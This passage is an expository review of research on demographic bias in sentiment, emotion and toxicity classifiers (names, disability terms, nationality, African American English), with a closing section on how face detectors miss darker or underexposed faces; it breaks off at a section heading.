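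*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison with a much larger vocabulary of emotion words. Both African American and European American names were closer to positive emotions than to negative ones, but European American names were more so. An African American name may therefore lower a score only relative to another name. Women's and men's names showed no clear difference. Hand-picked word lists can also miss biases that nobody thought to test, such as one against certain Indian surnames. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) searched for such associations automatically and found racial, gender, religious and age biases that largely matched human stereotypes.

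An association in an embedding is not yet a sentiment score. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial from a project that builds a database of word meanings, adds the missing steps with standard parts:

1. Look up the GloVe vectors of the words in a common lexicon of positive and negative words.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the positive vectors from the negative ones, keeping 10% of the words for testing.
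3. Score any other word by the classifier's log-odds that it is positive.
4. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

The classifier labeled 95% of the test words correctly, but it gave "My name is Emily" a score of 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" a score of −0.47. Each sentence's score is the average of its four word scores, and only the name differs, so the scores of the two names must be 4 × 2.70 = 10.8 apart. For comparison, "easygoing" scored 8.7 and "fidget" scored −9.9. An invitation to get Italian food scored 2.04, and the same invitation with "Mexican" scored 0.39.

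Names receive sentiment scores even though nobody labelled them. The classifier finds the direction in the 300-dimensional space that best separates positive from negative words, and every other word has a position along that direction, whether or not it expresses sentiment. Adding 800 neutral words to the training data made little difference.

Scores varied a great deal between individual names, so comparing a single pair proves little. Across 153 names in four ethnic groups, the group accounted for 21% of the variation in score. The ratio of variation between groups to variation within them was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for an embedding trained on Google News, so the rougher parts of the Web were not the only source. ConceptNet's own embedding, which includes a step to remove prejudice, lowered the ratio to 3.8 and raised accuracy to 97.5%. The gap between groups was evidently not necessary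 for accuracy, although this embedding also differs from GloVe in other ways.

### Pretrained language models

BERT and similar language models learn by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. They give a word a different vector in each sentence, so in principle the context could cancel the associations the word has on its own.

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT associates disability with negative words. They had BERT complete sentences that began with phrases such as "a deaf person is" and took its ten most likely words. They then put each word into the sentence "A person is …" and scored it with Google's sentiment tool, so that the disability phrase could not affect the score. For most of the disability phrases, BERT suggested more negative words than it did for phrases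 that did not mention a disability.

To see where such associations might come from, the researchers examined 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness. People had labelled 21% of these as toxic, against 8% of all comments in the dataset. The researchers took equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from this group and compared them with an equally balanced sample that did not mention mental illness. "Homeless", "guns", "drugs", "help" and "treatment" were among the words more common in the comments that mentioned mental illness. Both sets contained the same share of toxic comments, so toxicity cannot explain the difference. BERT was not trained on these comments, so the comparison shows which words tend to accompany mentions of mental illness but does not identify the texts that shaped the model.

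### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Some readers of the ConceptNet tutorial objected that nobody builds serious programs this way. In reply, ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) cited Perspective API, a tool from an offshoot of Google that rates comments for toxicity. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) provided broader evidence from 219 submissions by 50 teams to a public competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1. Many of the teams had used lexicons and pretrained networks as well as the competition's labelled tweets.

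Each submission predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet's writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer felt overall (valence). Besides the ordinary test tweets, every team had to score 8,640 short sentences without being told where they came from. The organisers explained only afterwards that these sentences, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus, were a test for bias.

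The sentences come from 11 templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "Latisha feels angry", and four are neutral, as in "I saw Latisha in the market". Each template is filled with 60 different names or phrases for a person. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 are ten matched pairs of phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". With 20 emotion words, each emotional template produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, while each neutral template produces 60.

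For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the score of each "sister" sentence with that of its "brother" sentence, and the average over women's names with the average over men's, which gave 1,584 pairs of scores per submission. For race, they compared the average over the 20 African American names with the average over the 20 European American names, in 144 pairs. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference was further from zero than chance would explain. Some of the 438 tests would pass the usual 5% limit by luck, so they applied the Bonferroni correction and required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

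| Predicted quantity | Submissions | Gender: higher for women / higher for men / neither | Race: higher for African American names / higher for European American names / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 / 13 / 12 | 28 / 7 / 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 / 23 / 11 | 29 / 12 / 5 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 / 8 / 12 | 7 / 30 / 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 / 16 / 12 | 35 / 5 / 6 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 / 9 / 5 | 4 / 29 / 3 |

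Scores differed consistently by gender in 76% of the submissions and by race in 85%. The submissions mostly predicted more anger, fear and sadness for African American names, and more joy and positive feeling for European American names. The gender differences were less uniform. Most submissions predicted more joy for women and more fear for men, but they were almost evenly split on sadness.

The average differences were small, at most 0.03 in the submissions with a consistent bias. For race, the averages were at most about 0.012. The largest difference in any one pair was 0.34, from a change of gender. That figure must exclude the least accurate system, whose differences ranged from −1 to 1. The racial figures look smaller partly because each is averaged over 20 names, and a single name can move a score by more than the average.

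Submissions classed as "neither" could still be sensitive to gender. In the anger task, the scores of the 12 submissions in that category changed by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as the others' scores, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. Most of the submissions without a consistent gender difference also did badly on the real tweets. Among the five most accurate systems in each task, four showed a consistent racial difference for anger, four for fear, and all five for each of the other three tasks, so a team that chose its system by accuracy would probably have chosen a biased one.

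### What the labelled tweets contributed

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own simple program, which used only the individual words in the competition's tweets. It had no lexicon, embedding or pretrained network, so any bias had to come from the labelled tweets.

Changing the gender noticeably altered the system's scores. Its highest and lowest score differences were 0.09 to 0.20 apart, depending on the task. This is plausible because people often tweet about "my mom" or "my boyfriend", so these words had many chances to coincide with an emotion. The labelled tweets alone can therefore produce a gender bias.

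For race, the same distance was under 0.002. Unlike most submissions, the simple program predicted slightly more anger, fear and sadness for European American names and slightly higher valence for African American names. It agreed with the majority only on joy.

This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the racial bias came from the outside resources, where researchers had already found the same associations. Many of the 40 names may have been rare in the tweets. If so, a program that counts words could learn almost nothing about them, and the direction of such a small effect means little. A neural network might also learn more from the same tweets than a word-counting program can. Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that different methods and resources can strengthen, reverse or mask a bias in the training data, and they lacked details of what each team had used. Retraining the same systems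 with and without each resource would show how much that resource contributed to the bias.

### Names and disability terms in real sentences

To test ordinary writing rather than short, plain template sentences, Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with names in 4,000 real comments from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum. They used the names of controversial public figures, chosen by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages. For an average comment, the highest and lowest scores produced by different names were 0.36 to 0.42 apart on a scale from −1 to +1. The standard deviation across names was only 0.07 to 0.08, so a few names produced scores far from the rest. Because the researchers picked names likely to have strong associations, these results are better evidence of how far a score can move than of how far a typical name moves it.

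Hutchinson and colleagues used the same method with 56 phrases for disabled people and 1,000 Reddit sentences. They separated phrases that style guides recommend, such as "a blind person", from ones they advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person". A different score may be justified for an insulting phrase, so the recommended phrases are a better test. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for the discouraged ones. Insulting phrases also explained some of the lower scores from Google's sentiment tool, but many recommended phrases lowered its scores too.

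*Automated Ableism* covers four sentiment tools. Its researchers took posts from Reddit and Twitter that contained "disability" or "disabled" and replaced those words with other terms. The resulting sentences had these mean scores:

| Tool | Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | Everyday terms, such as "deaf" | Terms for non-disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| TextBlob | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
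| Google | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| DistilBERT | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 |

VADER, which uses a lexicon and a set of rules, gave its lowest scores to the clinical terms, while TextBlob gave its lowest to the everyday ones. Their word lists would explain this. "Loss", "disorder" and "depression" are negative in most contexts, and a lexicon scores them the same way when they are part of a diagnosis. "Blind" has a negative score in TextBlob wherever it occurs.

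The evidence of bias in Google's tool is weaker. In the study's template sentences, adding disability terms lowered its scores by 0.04 or 0.02, while adding ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered them by 0.05. The scores from DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, did fall more for disability terms, by 0.13 and 0.15, than for ordinary adjectives, by 0.05.

### Age and nationality

Explicit age words such as "old" and "young" affect sentiment scores, and so do words that tend to go with one age group. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz and colleagues tested 15 sentiment models and 10 versions of GloVe. They found significant age bias in many of them and reduced it by changing the training data.

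Some of the largest nationality effects were found using real tweets. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) tested widely used Twitter classifiers by making small changes to such tweets. Certain country names changed predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%, and of hate speech by up to 23%. These are maxima, so most names will have had less effect. In every classifier, how favourable the predictions were depended on the language spoken in the country.

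Barriere and Cifuentes also looked for effects of pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and a higher probability suggests that its training text contained more like it. These probabilities correlated with the emotions that the classifiers predicted. The researchers then compared versions of the same sentence with different names to exclude effects of grammar. The results suggested that pretraining mattered more for names from English-speaking countries. The correlation supports the idea that a name's effect on the prediction comes partly from unlabelled text, but it doesn't show which passages are responsible.

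### Large language models

Developers now often ask a large language model for the sentiment of a text instead of training a separate program. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran a counterfactual test of 16 such models, with 1.9 billion data points. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies into about 1,000 sentences per task, and tested the models in English, Russian and Chinese with four forms of prompt. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label, so the name should have made no difference.

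Sentiment was one of four tasks for each kind of name and supplied about a quarter of the data. The model had to choose between positive (3 points), neutral (2) and negative (1). The researchers weighted these points by the model's probabilities to get a score, and then compared it with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

bias = (score with this name − mean score over all names) ÷ standard deviation over all names

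Each name's value is the result averaged over sentences. A value of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the average name. This scaling makes different tasks comparable, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the effect. If every name scored within a hundredth of a point of every other, the extreme names would still get large values.

Countries differed less on sentiment than on any other task. Most were close to neutral, and the clear exceptions were Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. European firms got better sentiment scores than African ones, and publicly traded firms scored better than private or state-owned ones.

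The audit's most striking scores combine sentiment with other tasks, such as judging a country's credibility or the seriousness of a legal violation. On this combined measure, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, and countries of the Global South −0.053. Women in politics averaged 0.075 and men −0.019.

The comparisons between models also combine all the tasks. Larger models had a mean absolute bias of 0.105 and smaller ones 0.076, a small effect by the usual standards (0.29 standard deviations). Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the figure from 0.432 to 0.346. The reported effect size is 0.086, which is negligible on the researchers' own scale. The paper also gives 0.432 and 0.346 as figures for the variation between languages, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Its direction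 is better supported, since the untuned versions of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba deviated clearly more than the tuned ones. Tuning did not change which names the models favored.

A first name alone can shape the predictions for an unfamiliar politician. The politicians whom the models treated most alike mostly shared a first name, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz or Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Żalek. The models often treated such pairs more alike than members of the same party. With little specific information about the person, the models apparently relied on associations with the first name.

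Names with a strong bias in either direction also had more errors, so prediction dependence and error disparity occurred together here. North Korea's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10 below average across all tasks. On sentiment alone, the largest drops were about 0.05 to 0.06. Most names stayed close to the average.

All 16 models have weights that anyone can download, and the newest dates from April 2025. The audit therefore does not cover the leading commercial models of 2026.

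In October, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*) asked small downloadable models which of two first names better fitted the gap in each of 30 sentences, such as one about a person filling out taxes. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were more female, older, more popular and whiter. Gender had the strongest influence and race the weakest. Two of the five models with reported estimates slightly preferred less white names.

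The order of the names mattered more than any of these attributes. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name over the second were between 2.5 and 22 to 1. Some preferences are also reasonable, since a name that was popular in the 1980s is a better guess than one from the 2010s if the sentence mentions a 45th birthday. Choosing who is more likely to fill out taxes is also not a sentiment judgment, so the study shows that names still carry demographic associations in these models, but not that names change a sentiment score.

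*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few notable differences between demographic groups in the sentiment of text written by language models. However, texts about baby boomers were the most positive of any age group when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and the least positive when Command R+ did.

Language models can also change their answers when the same prompt is repeated, and in a name test this variation can look like bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical decisions, measured this variation. One model changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0% of repeats of an identical prompt, but in only 8.6% of cases when the patient's name changed. The two figures are not quite comparable because the name comparisons shared a random seed and the repeats did not. Still, without the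 repeated prompts as a baseline, the 8.6% might have looked like discrimination. Elbouanani and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using the models' label probabilities instead of sampled answers.

### Artificial sentences and small effects

Few people write sentences like "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", so a program's reaction to them might not carry over to real text. Names and identity terms also changed scores in the tests on real comments and tweets, which partly addresses this objection. Elbouanani and colleagues calculated each name's bias once from generated sentences and once from existing datasets. The correlation between the two was 0.70 to 0.98 for sentiment towards politicians in news articles, depending on the model and language, and 0.73 to 0.95 for sentiment towards companies in financial texts.

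These correlations mean that largely the same names scored high or low, not that the gaps were equally wide. The real sentences were also not entirely natural, because the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them to remove clues such as gender and place. *BTC-SAM* (2025) takes a middle course by having a language model write varied test sentences about one group and then produce matching versions for another. A test's result can still depend on how its designers build the sentences.

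The objection that the effects are small is stronger for some results than for others. Disability terms lowered VADER's scores by 0.25, an eighth of the whole range. The average racial difference in the 2018 competition was about a hundredth of the range. A shift of that size changes the label only of messages already very close to the threshold.

Small differences in score matter more when someone averages over many texts. Suppose an analyst compares the average anger scores of a million posts about one group and a million posts about another. Random errors in individual posts nearly cancel, but a program that adds 0.01 to the score of every post about the first group raises that group's average by 0.01, however many posts there are. If the posts about the second group are actually angrier by 0.005, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the posts about the first group are angrier.

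## How dialect is misread as anger

A writer's dialect can reveal their group even when the text doesn't mention it. African American English has its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary. Many African Americans speak it, though not all do, and some of its speakers are not African American. In this dialect, "I be out every Friday" describes a habit, "she done left already" describes a completed action, and "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the toxicity tool Perspective API rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

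Scores like these can come from how people label the training data. An annotator who doesn't know the usage may take it for an insult and mark the message as hostile. If enough annotators do this, a model learns to treat the dialect feature as a sign of hostility, much as a model trained on CelebA learns to treat gender as a sign of blond hair. Most blond people in CelebA are women, though, whereas the correlation between dialect and hostility may exist only in the labels.

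If the annotators who misread the dialect also label the test set, testing won't reveal the mistake. Suppose speakers of the dialect would call 100 messages friendly, but outside annotators label 30 of them angry. A model that reproduces the annotators' labels perfectly will have no errors when tested against those labels, but its false positive rate for anger is 30% when measured against the speakers' labels.

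### Early evidence from Twitter

To find the dialect online, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59.2 million tweets to the small census areas they came from and built a statistical model linking words to the areas' racial make-up. A popular language identifier classified 13.2% of the tweets from users of Black-aligned language as not English, against 7.6% for white-aligned language. Nearly all of these tweets were English. Analysts often discard foreign-language messages before they score sentiment, so some dialect speakers' opinions would never be counted. Blodgett and colleagues warned that sentiment programs might also misjudge the opinions that remained.

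Sap and colleagues used this dialect model on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and abuse. In the smaller one, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" (r = 0.42). They trained a classifier on this collection and compared its errors by dialect:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
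|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets wrongly called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier looks more accurate on dialect tweets, although it wrongly flags almost half (46.3%) of the inoffensive ones. Only 5.7% of its answers on the dialect were wrong, so tweets not labelled offensive can make up at most 5.7/46.3, or 12%, of the dialect tweets. The annotators therefore labelled at least 88% offensive, and a program that nearly always answers "offensive" will score well. Some of the imbalance comes from how the tweets were collected, since the original researchers searched for terms from a hate speech list. But if the annotators misread even some of that 88%, the test counts the classifier's identical misreadings as correct.

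The correlation would also appear if the dialect tweets really were more offensive. To test this, Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowdworkers rate the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without extra information, workers said that a dialect tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Part of the label therefore depended on the reader's assumptions about the writer. However, the drop may overstate the original error because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

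Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five classifiers were biased against African American English. The bias usually shrank when they compared tweets containing the same keyword, but it did not disappear.

The dialect's words and spellings can also change a sentiment tool's score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared a sentence about friends on a porch with a dialect version that used a reclaimed slur for "friends". On a scale from −1 to +1, Flair, which learns from examples, scored the first 0.98 and the second −0.73. VADER and TextBlob, which rely on word lists, scored both 0.

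### Which annotators see hostility

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested 641 people and found no clear difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they considered the dialect. Only five of the posts in that test were in the dialect and only 13% of the annotators were Black, so the test could have missed a small difference. Race is also an imperfect measure of who speaks the dialect.

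Annotators' attitudes predicted the ratings somewhat better. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated dialect posts as more offensive, though these effects were also small. Recruiting annotators by race alone may therefore do little to correct the labels. A stronger check would use people who speak the dialect.

### Measuring dialect density

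Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, did this for emotion. They started with 5.8 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and removed very short ones and those with links, which left 2.7 million. They then gave each tweet a dialect density, a score for how strongly it shows features of African American English:

dialect density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅) ÷ 15

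Each f measures one feature, rescaled from 0 to 1. The features include habitual "be", completed "done", "ain't", a missing "is" or "are" (as in "she a nurse"), local slang, the reclaimed n-word and "ass" used as a pronoun or for emphasis. Software finds some of them by searching for specific words and others by analysing the grammar. As a check, the researchers compared density with census data and found that it rose with a neighbourhood's share of Black residents (r = 0.68).

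A tweet counted as dialect-heavy if it scored at least 0.07. One feature at full strength adds 1/15, or about 0.067, so a tweet needs only slightly more than that to qualify.

Twelve annotators then labelled 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, for seven emotions. Three were African American speakers of the dialect, and only their labels counted for the dialect-heavy tweets, while all twelve contributed labels for the rest. Dorn and colleagues called the result a "silver" standard rather than a gold one because such a small group could not represent a whole community.

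### False anger and missed joy

SpanEmo, a BERT-based emotion classifier popular with researchers, found anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy tweets in which speakers of the dialect saw none. Its false positive rate for anger was 25% on tweets with little or no dialect. Both rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of only 0.05.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made fewer such mistakes, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets. Its average was 12%, so the two rates were probably about 7% and 20%. It also missed joy four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets, though it still recognised most of the joyful ones, since it missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall. Another BERT-style classifier, RobertaGo, wrongly detected anger 2.3 times as often in dialect-heavy tweets.

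A developer who checked only averages over all the emotions would have missed these differences. On the full sample, 55% of the emotions that GPT-4o-mini reported were correct, and it found 70% of those present. On the dialect-heavy tweets alone, the figures were 57% and 69%.

To find out which features mattered, Dorn and colleagues fitted a regression for each annotator and model that predicted its emotion labels from the dialect features. The table gives the average size of the statistically significant coefficients:

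| Feature | Speakers of the dialect | Other annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| "Ass" as pronoun or emphasis | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both the models and the outside annotators relied more than the speakers did on features that look like profanity. For speakers, the strongest feature was "done" marking a completed action (0.29), which isn't profane. However, the models' coefficients are not much larger than the speakers', and the averages are less reliable because they leave out non-significant coefficients.

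The speakers marked more anger than the outside annotators did, in dialect-heavy tweets as well as in the others, which complicates the idea that outsiders simply see too much anger. The speakers also marked more of every other emotion, except disgust in dialect-heavy tweets, which outsiders marked more often. The groups evidently differed in which tweets they considered angry, as well as in how many. The outputs of the four better models matched the outsiders' labels more closely than the speakers' for anger, disgust and joy.

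Learning from outsiders' labels would explain this, but the study did not examine the models' training labels. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same tweets, once with outsiders' labels and once with speakers' labels.

### Anger on the map

Dorn and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with the racial make-up of Los Angeles neighbourhoods. Predicted anger rose with the share of Black residents (r = 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (r = −0.51). Predicted joy fell slightly as the Black share rose (r = −0.10). These correlations are medians across models, excluding GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets because of the cost.

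This is weaker evidence of error than the annotated sample, because nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets and people in different neighbourhoods may write about different things. The medians also include models whose agreement with human annotators was barely better than chance. But anyone who used such a program to map a city's mood would see more anger in Black neighbourhoods and could not tell from the map how much of it was false.

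### Could the labelling explain the gap?

The two sets of tweets had different annotators, so part of the gap might come from the labelling. Two speakers of the dialect labelled most of the dialect-heavy tweets, but 24% of these tweets had only one annotator, while the other tweets had an average of 3.4 annotators each. A lone annotator may miss anger that a second would notice, and a correct prediction of anger would then count as a false positive.

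Two facts suggest that this explains little of SpanEmo's 35-point gap. The speakers agreed with each other about anger more than the outsiders did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The speakers also marked more anger, which should have reduced the number of false positives on the dialect-heavy tweets.

A more serious limitation is that the study had only three speakers. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found in three datasets that annotators differ in how broadly they apply emotion labels. The three speakers may simply have applied them broadly, and three people are too few to separate personal habit from knowledge of the dialect. Slang has also changed since 2014, and companies have replaced the language models in the study.

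The two sets also contained different tweets. If the dialect-heavy set included more joking insults, a model might misread them in any dialect. The study therefore shows an error disparity, but it cannot show that dialect alone changes the output.

### A model tuned on community texts

Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. The first three rows show how many times more often each error occurred on dialect-heavy tweets:

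| | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
| False anger | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False disgust | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missed joy | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Overall F1 score | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The researchers count this as an improvement in fairness, but it is small, and with a few hundred tweets in each set, the change for anger could easily be chance. Latimer was also slightly less accurate overall. The effect may be weak because more community writing does not teach a model which emotions speakers of the dialect would see in a tweet. Adding worked examples to the prompt, with explanations by speakers of the dialect, barely changed the models' overall accuracy.

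### Newer models

A counterfactual test can show whether dialect itself changes the output. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. He made a second version of each with grammatical features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" and double negatives, but added no slurs or swearwords. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was angry.

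All 19 models answered "yes" more often for the dialect versions, by 15.3 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Eighteen models also called the dialect versions toxic more often, with an average increase of 9.1 percentage points across all 19. Grammar can therefore make a message seem angrier to a model even when the swearing stays the same, so the profanity-based features in the Los Angeles study do not fully explain the bias.

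The test has no human labels, so it shows that predictions depend on dialect but not which predictions were wrong. It also doesn't show how often models call a friendly message angry, since all the messages were confrontational. Törnberg presented the messages in batches of ten that mixed the two versions. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models associate dialect tweets with more negative traits when they judge texts together, so the gap might be smaller if a model saw one message at a time.

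*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses real tweets instead of dialect text generated by rules. A language model translated 17,479 dialect tweets into standard English, and six downloadable models then labeled the sentiment of both versions. The labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show that the dialect versions were labeled more negative.

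Some of the changes could reflect translation errors. To check, the researchers translated the tweets back into the dialect and kept only those that received the same label as the original and sounded natural to native speakers. Google's Gemma 3 gave matching labels to 86.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 84.9% before, so translation errors account for little of its inconsistency.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a related bias in ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. Nine of the ten associated speakers of African American English with negative adjectives when asked about a neighbour, and all ten did when asked about a roommate. But these are judgments of character, and a model could make them without misreading the emotion in a message.

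### Other varieties of English

Sentiment programs also do worse on some other varieties of English, though not necessarily because of biased labels. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) reports that models did worse on Google reviews of places in India than on reviews of places in Australia and Britain. The labels were the reviewers' own star ratings, so misreading by outside annotators cannot explain the gap. A shortage of Indian English in the training data is a likelier cause.

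The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes tests in which models trained on varieties such as British English lost accuracy on varieties such as Indian English, with the largest loss on sarcasm. A model that takes a sarcastic compliment literally will score it as positive, so a model unfamiliar with a variety can also miss a complaint.

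## Why face detectors miss some faces more than others

A face detector works from a camera's image, which may have lost much of a face, whereas a sentiment program receives exactly the words someone typed. A detector can also be worse for some groups because the training data has too few of their faces, just as a shortage of Indian English in training data probably makes sentiment programs worse at it. The two causes are hard to separate, because the people whose faces come out too dark are often the people whose faces are scarce in the data.

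How much either cause matters depends on which of the three types of detector is used, because each detects faces from different patterns in the pixels.

### Rectangles, edges and learned features

The oldest type is the Haar cascade, which Viola and Jones designed to be fast enough for live video (*Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, 2004). It slides a square window across a grey picture, first 24 pixels wide and then larger, and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside each window. Training selected these comparisons from about 160,000 possible ones, using 4,916 faces from a random crawl of the Web. The first comparison checks whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks, and the second checks whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose.

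The full detector arranges 6,060 comparisons into a sequence of 38 tests and rejects a window as soon as it fails one. The first test uses only two comparisons and rejects about half of the windows that contain no face. The detector is fast because most of a picture is background, so the longer tests rarely run.

The same design lets small disadvantages multiply. If d₁ is the share of faces that pass the first test, d₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then

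recall = d₁ × d₂ × … × d₃₈

If 99.9% of one group's faces pass each test, the cascade finds 96% of them. If the pass rate for another group is 99.5%, the cascade finds only 83%. A difference of 0.4 percentage points at each test more than quadruples the share of missed faces.

The next type uses histograms of oriented gradients. It divides the window into small cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. For each cell, it adds up the strength of the changes in each direction. A linear classifier then multiplies each total by a learned weight and adds the results. If the sum is high enough, the detector reports a face. Dlib, a free programming library, includes a detector of this type.

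The method rescales each cell by the contrast around it, so it should handle uneven light better than a cascade, which rescales the whole window at once. But its weights encode a fixed pattern of where a face's edges should be, and the edges don't match that pattern when someone tilts their head or wears a hat.

Neural detectors learn their own features from labelled pictures. The network proposes boxes and gives each one a confidence that it contains a face, and training penalises it for wrong confidences and badly placed boxes. Learning its own features lets the network handle far more varied faces, but it can fail on kinds of faces and pictures that are rare in the training set.

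That training set is often WIDER FACE, which has 32,203 pictures and 393,703 labelled faces. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, found that most of its faces have typical poses and normal lighting. MTCNN, one of the detectors trained on it, detected 66% of frontal faces in the researchers' own test pictures but only 36% of faces in profile.

### What underexposure does to a cascade

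A greyscale image stores each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a hypothetical detection window, a quarter of the pixels show the eye region, half show skin and a quarter show background. When the image is well exposed, the eyes have a value of 60, the skin 140 and the background 200, so the skin is 80 levels brighter than the eyes. If underexposure cuts every value to a fifth, that difference shrinks to 16 levels.

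The cascade has a defence against this. As Wang (2014), in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, explains, it first adjusts every window to the same average brightness and the same variance. What matters is therefore the difference divided by the standard deviation of the window's pixels:

| Picture | Eyes | Skin | Background | Skin minus eyes | Standard deviation | Adjusted difference |
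|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well exposed | 60 | 140 | 200 | 80 | 49.7 | 1.6 |
| Everything at half | 30 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| Everything at a fifth | 12 | 28 | 40 | 16 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Only the face at half | 30 | 70 | 200 | 40 | 64.2 | 0.6 |

The adjustment works perfectly when every pixel is at half its proper brightness. It would also work at a fifth, but the program may discard the face before adjusting it. Programs skip windows with very little variation because a nearly uniform patch rarely contains anything of interest. Wang's version skips those with a variance below 1. OpenCV, a free and widely used image library, is much stricter. Its cascade code, copied in Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project*, drops every window with a standard deviation of 10 or less before making any comparisons. It therefore drops a face that has a standard deviation of 9.9 at a fifth of its proper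 brightness.

The last row probably shows the more common problem. The camera has exposed for bright surroundings, and the face is dark against them. The bright background keeps the standard deviation high, so the adjustment no longer compensates for the dark face, and the difference falls from 1.6 to 0.6. If training had set the cut-off at 1, the window would fail the test.

Darker skin reflects less light, so with the same lamp and exposure a darker face falls lower on the brightness scale, much like the face in the last row. A longer exposure would restore the contrast but wash out the background. Real cameras also add noise that does not shrink with the light, so real dark pictures are somewhat worse than you would expect from these numbers.

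### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

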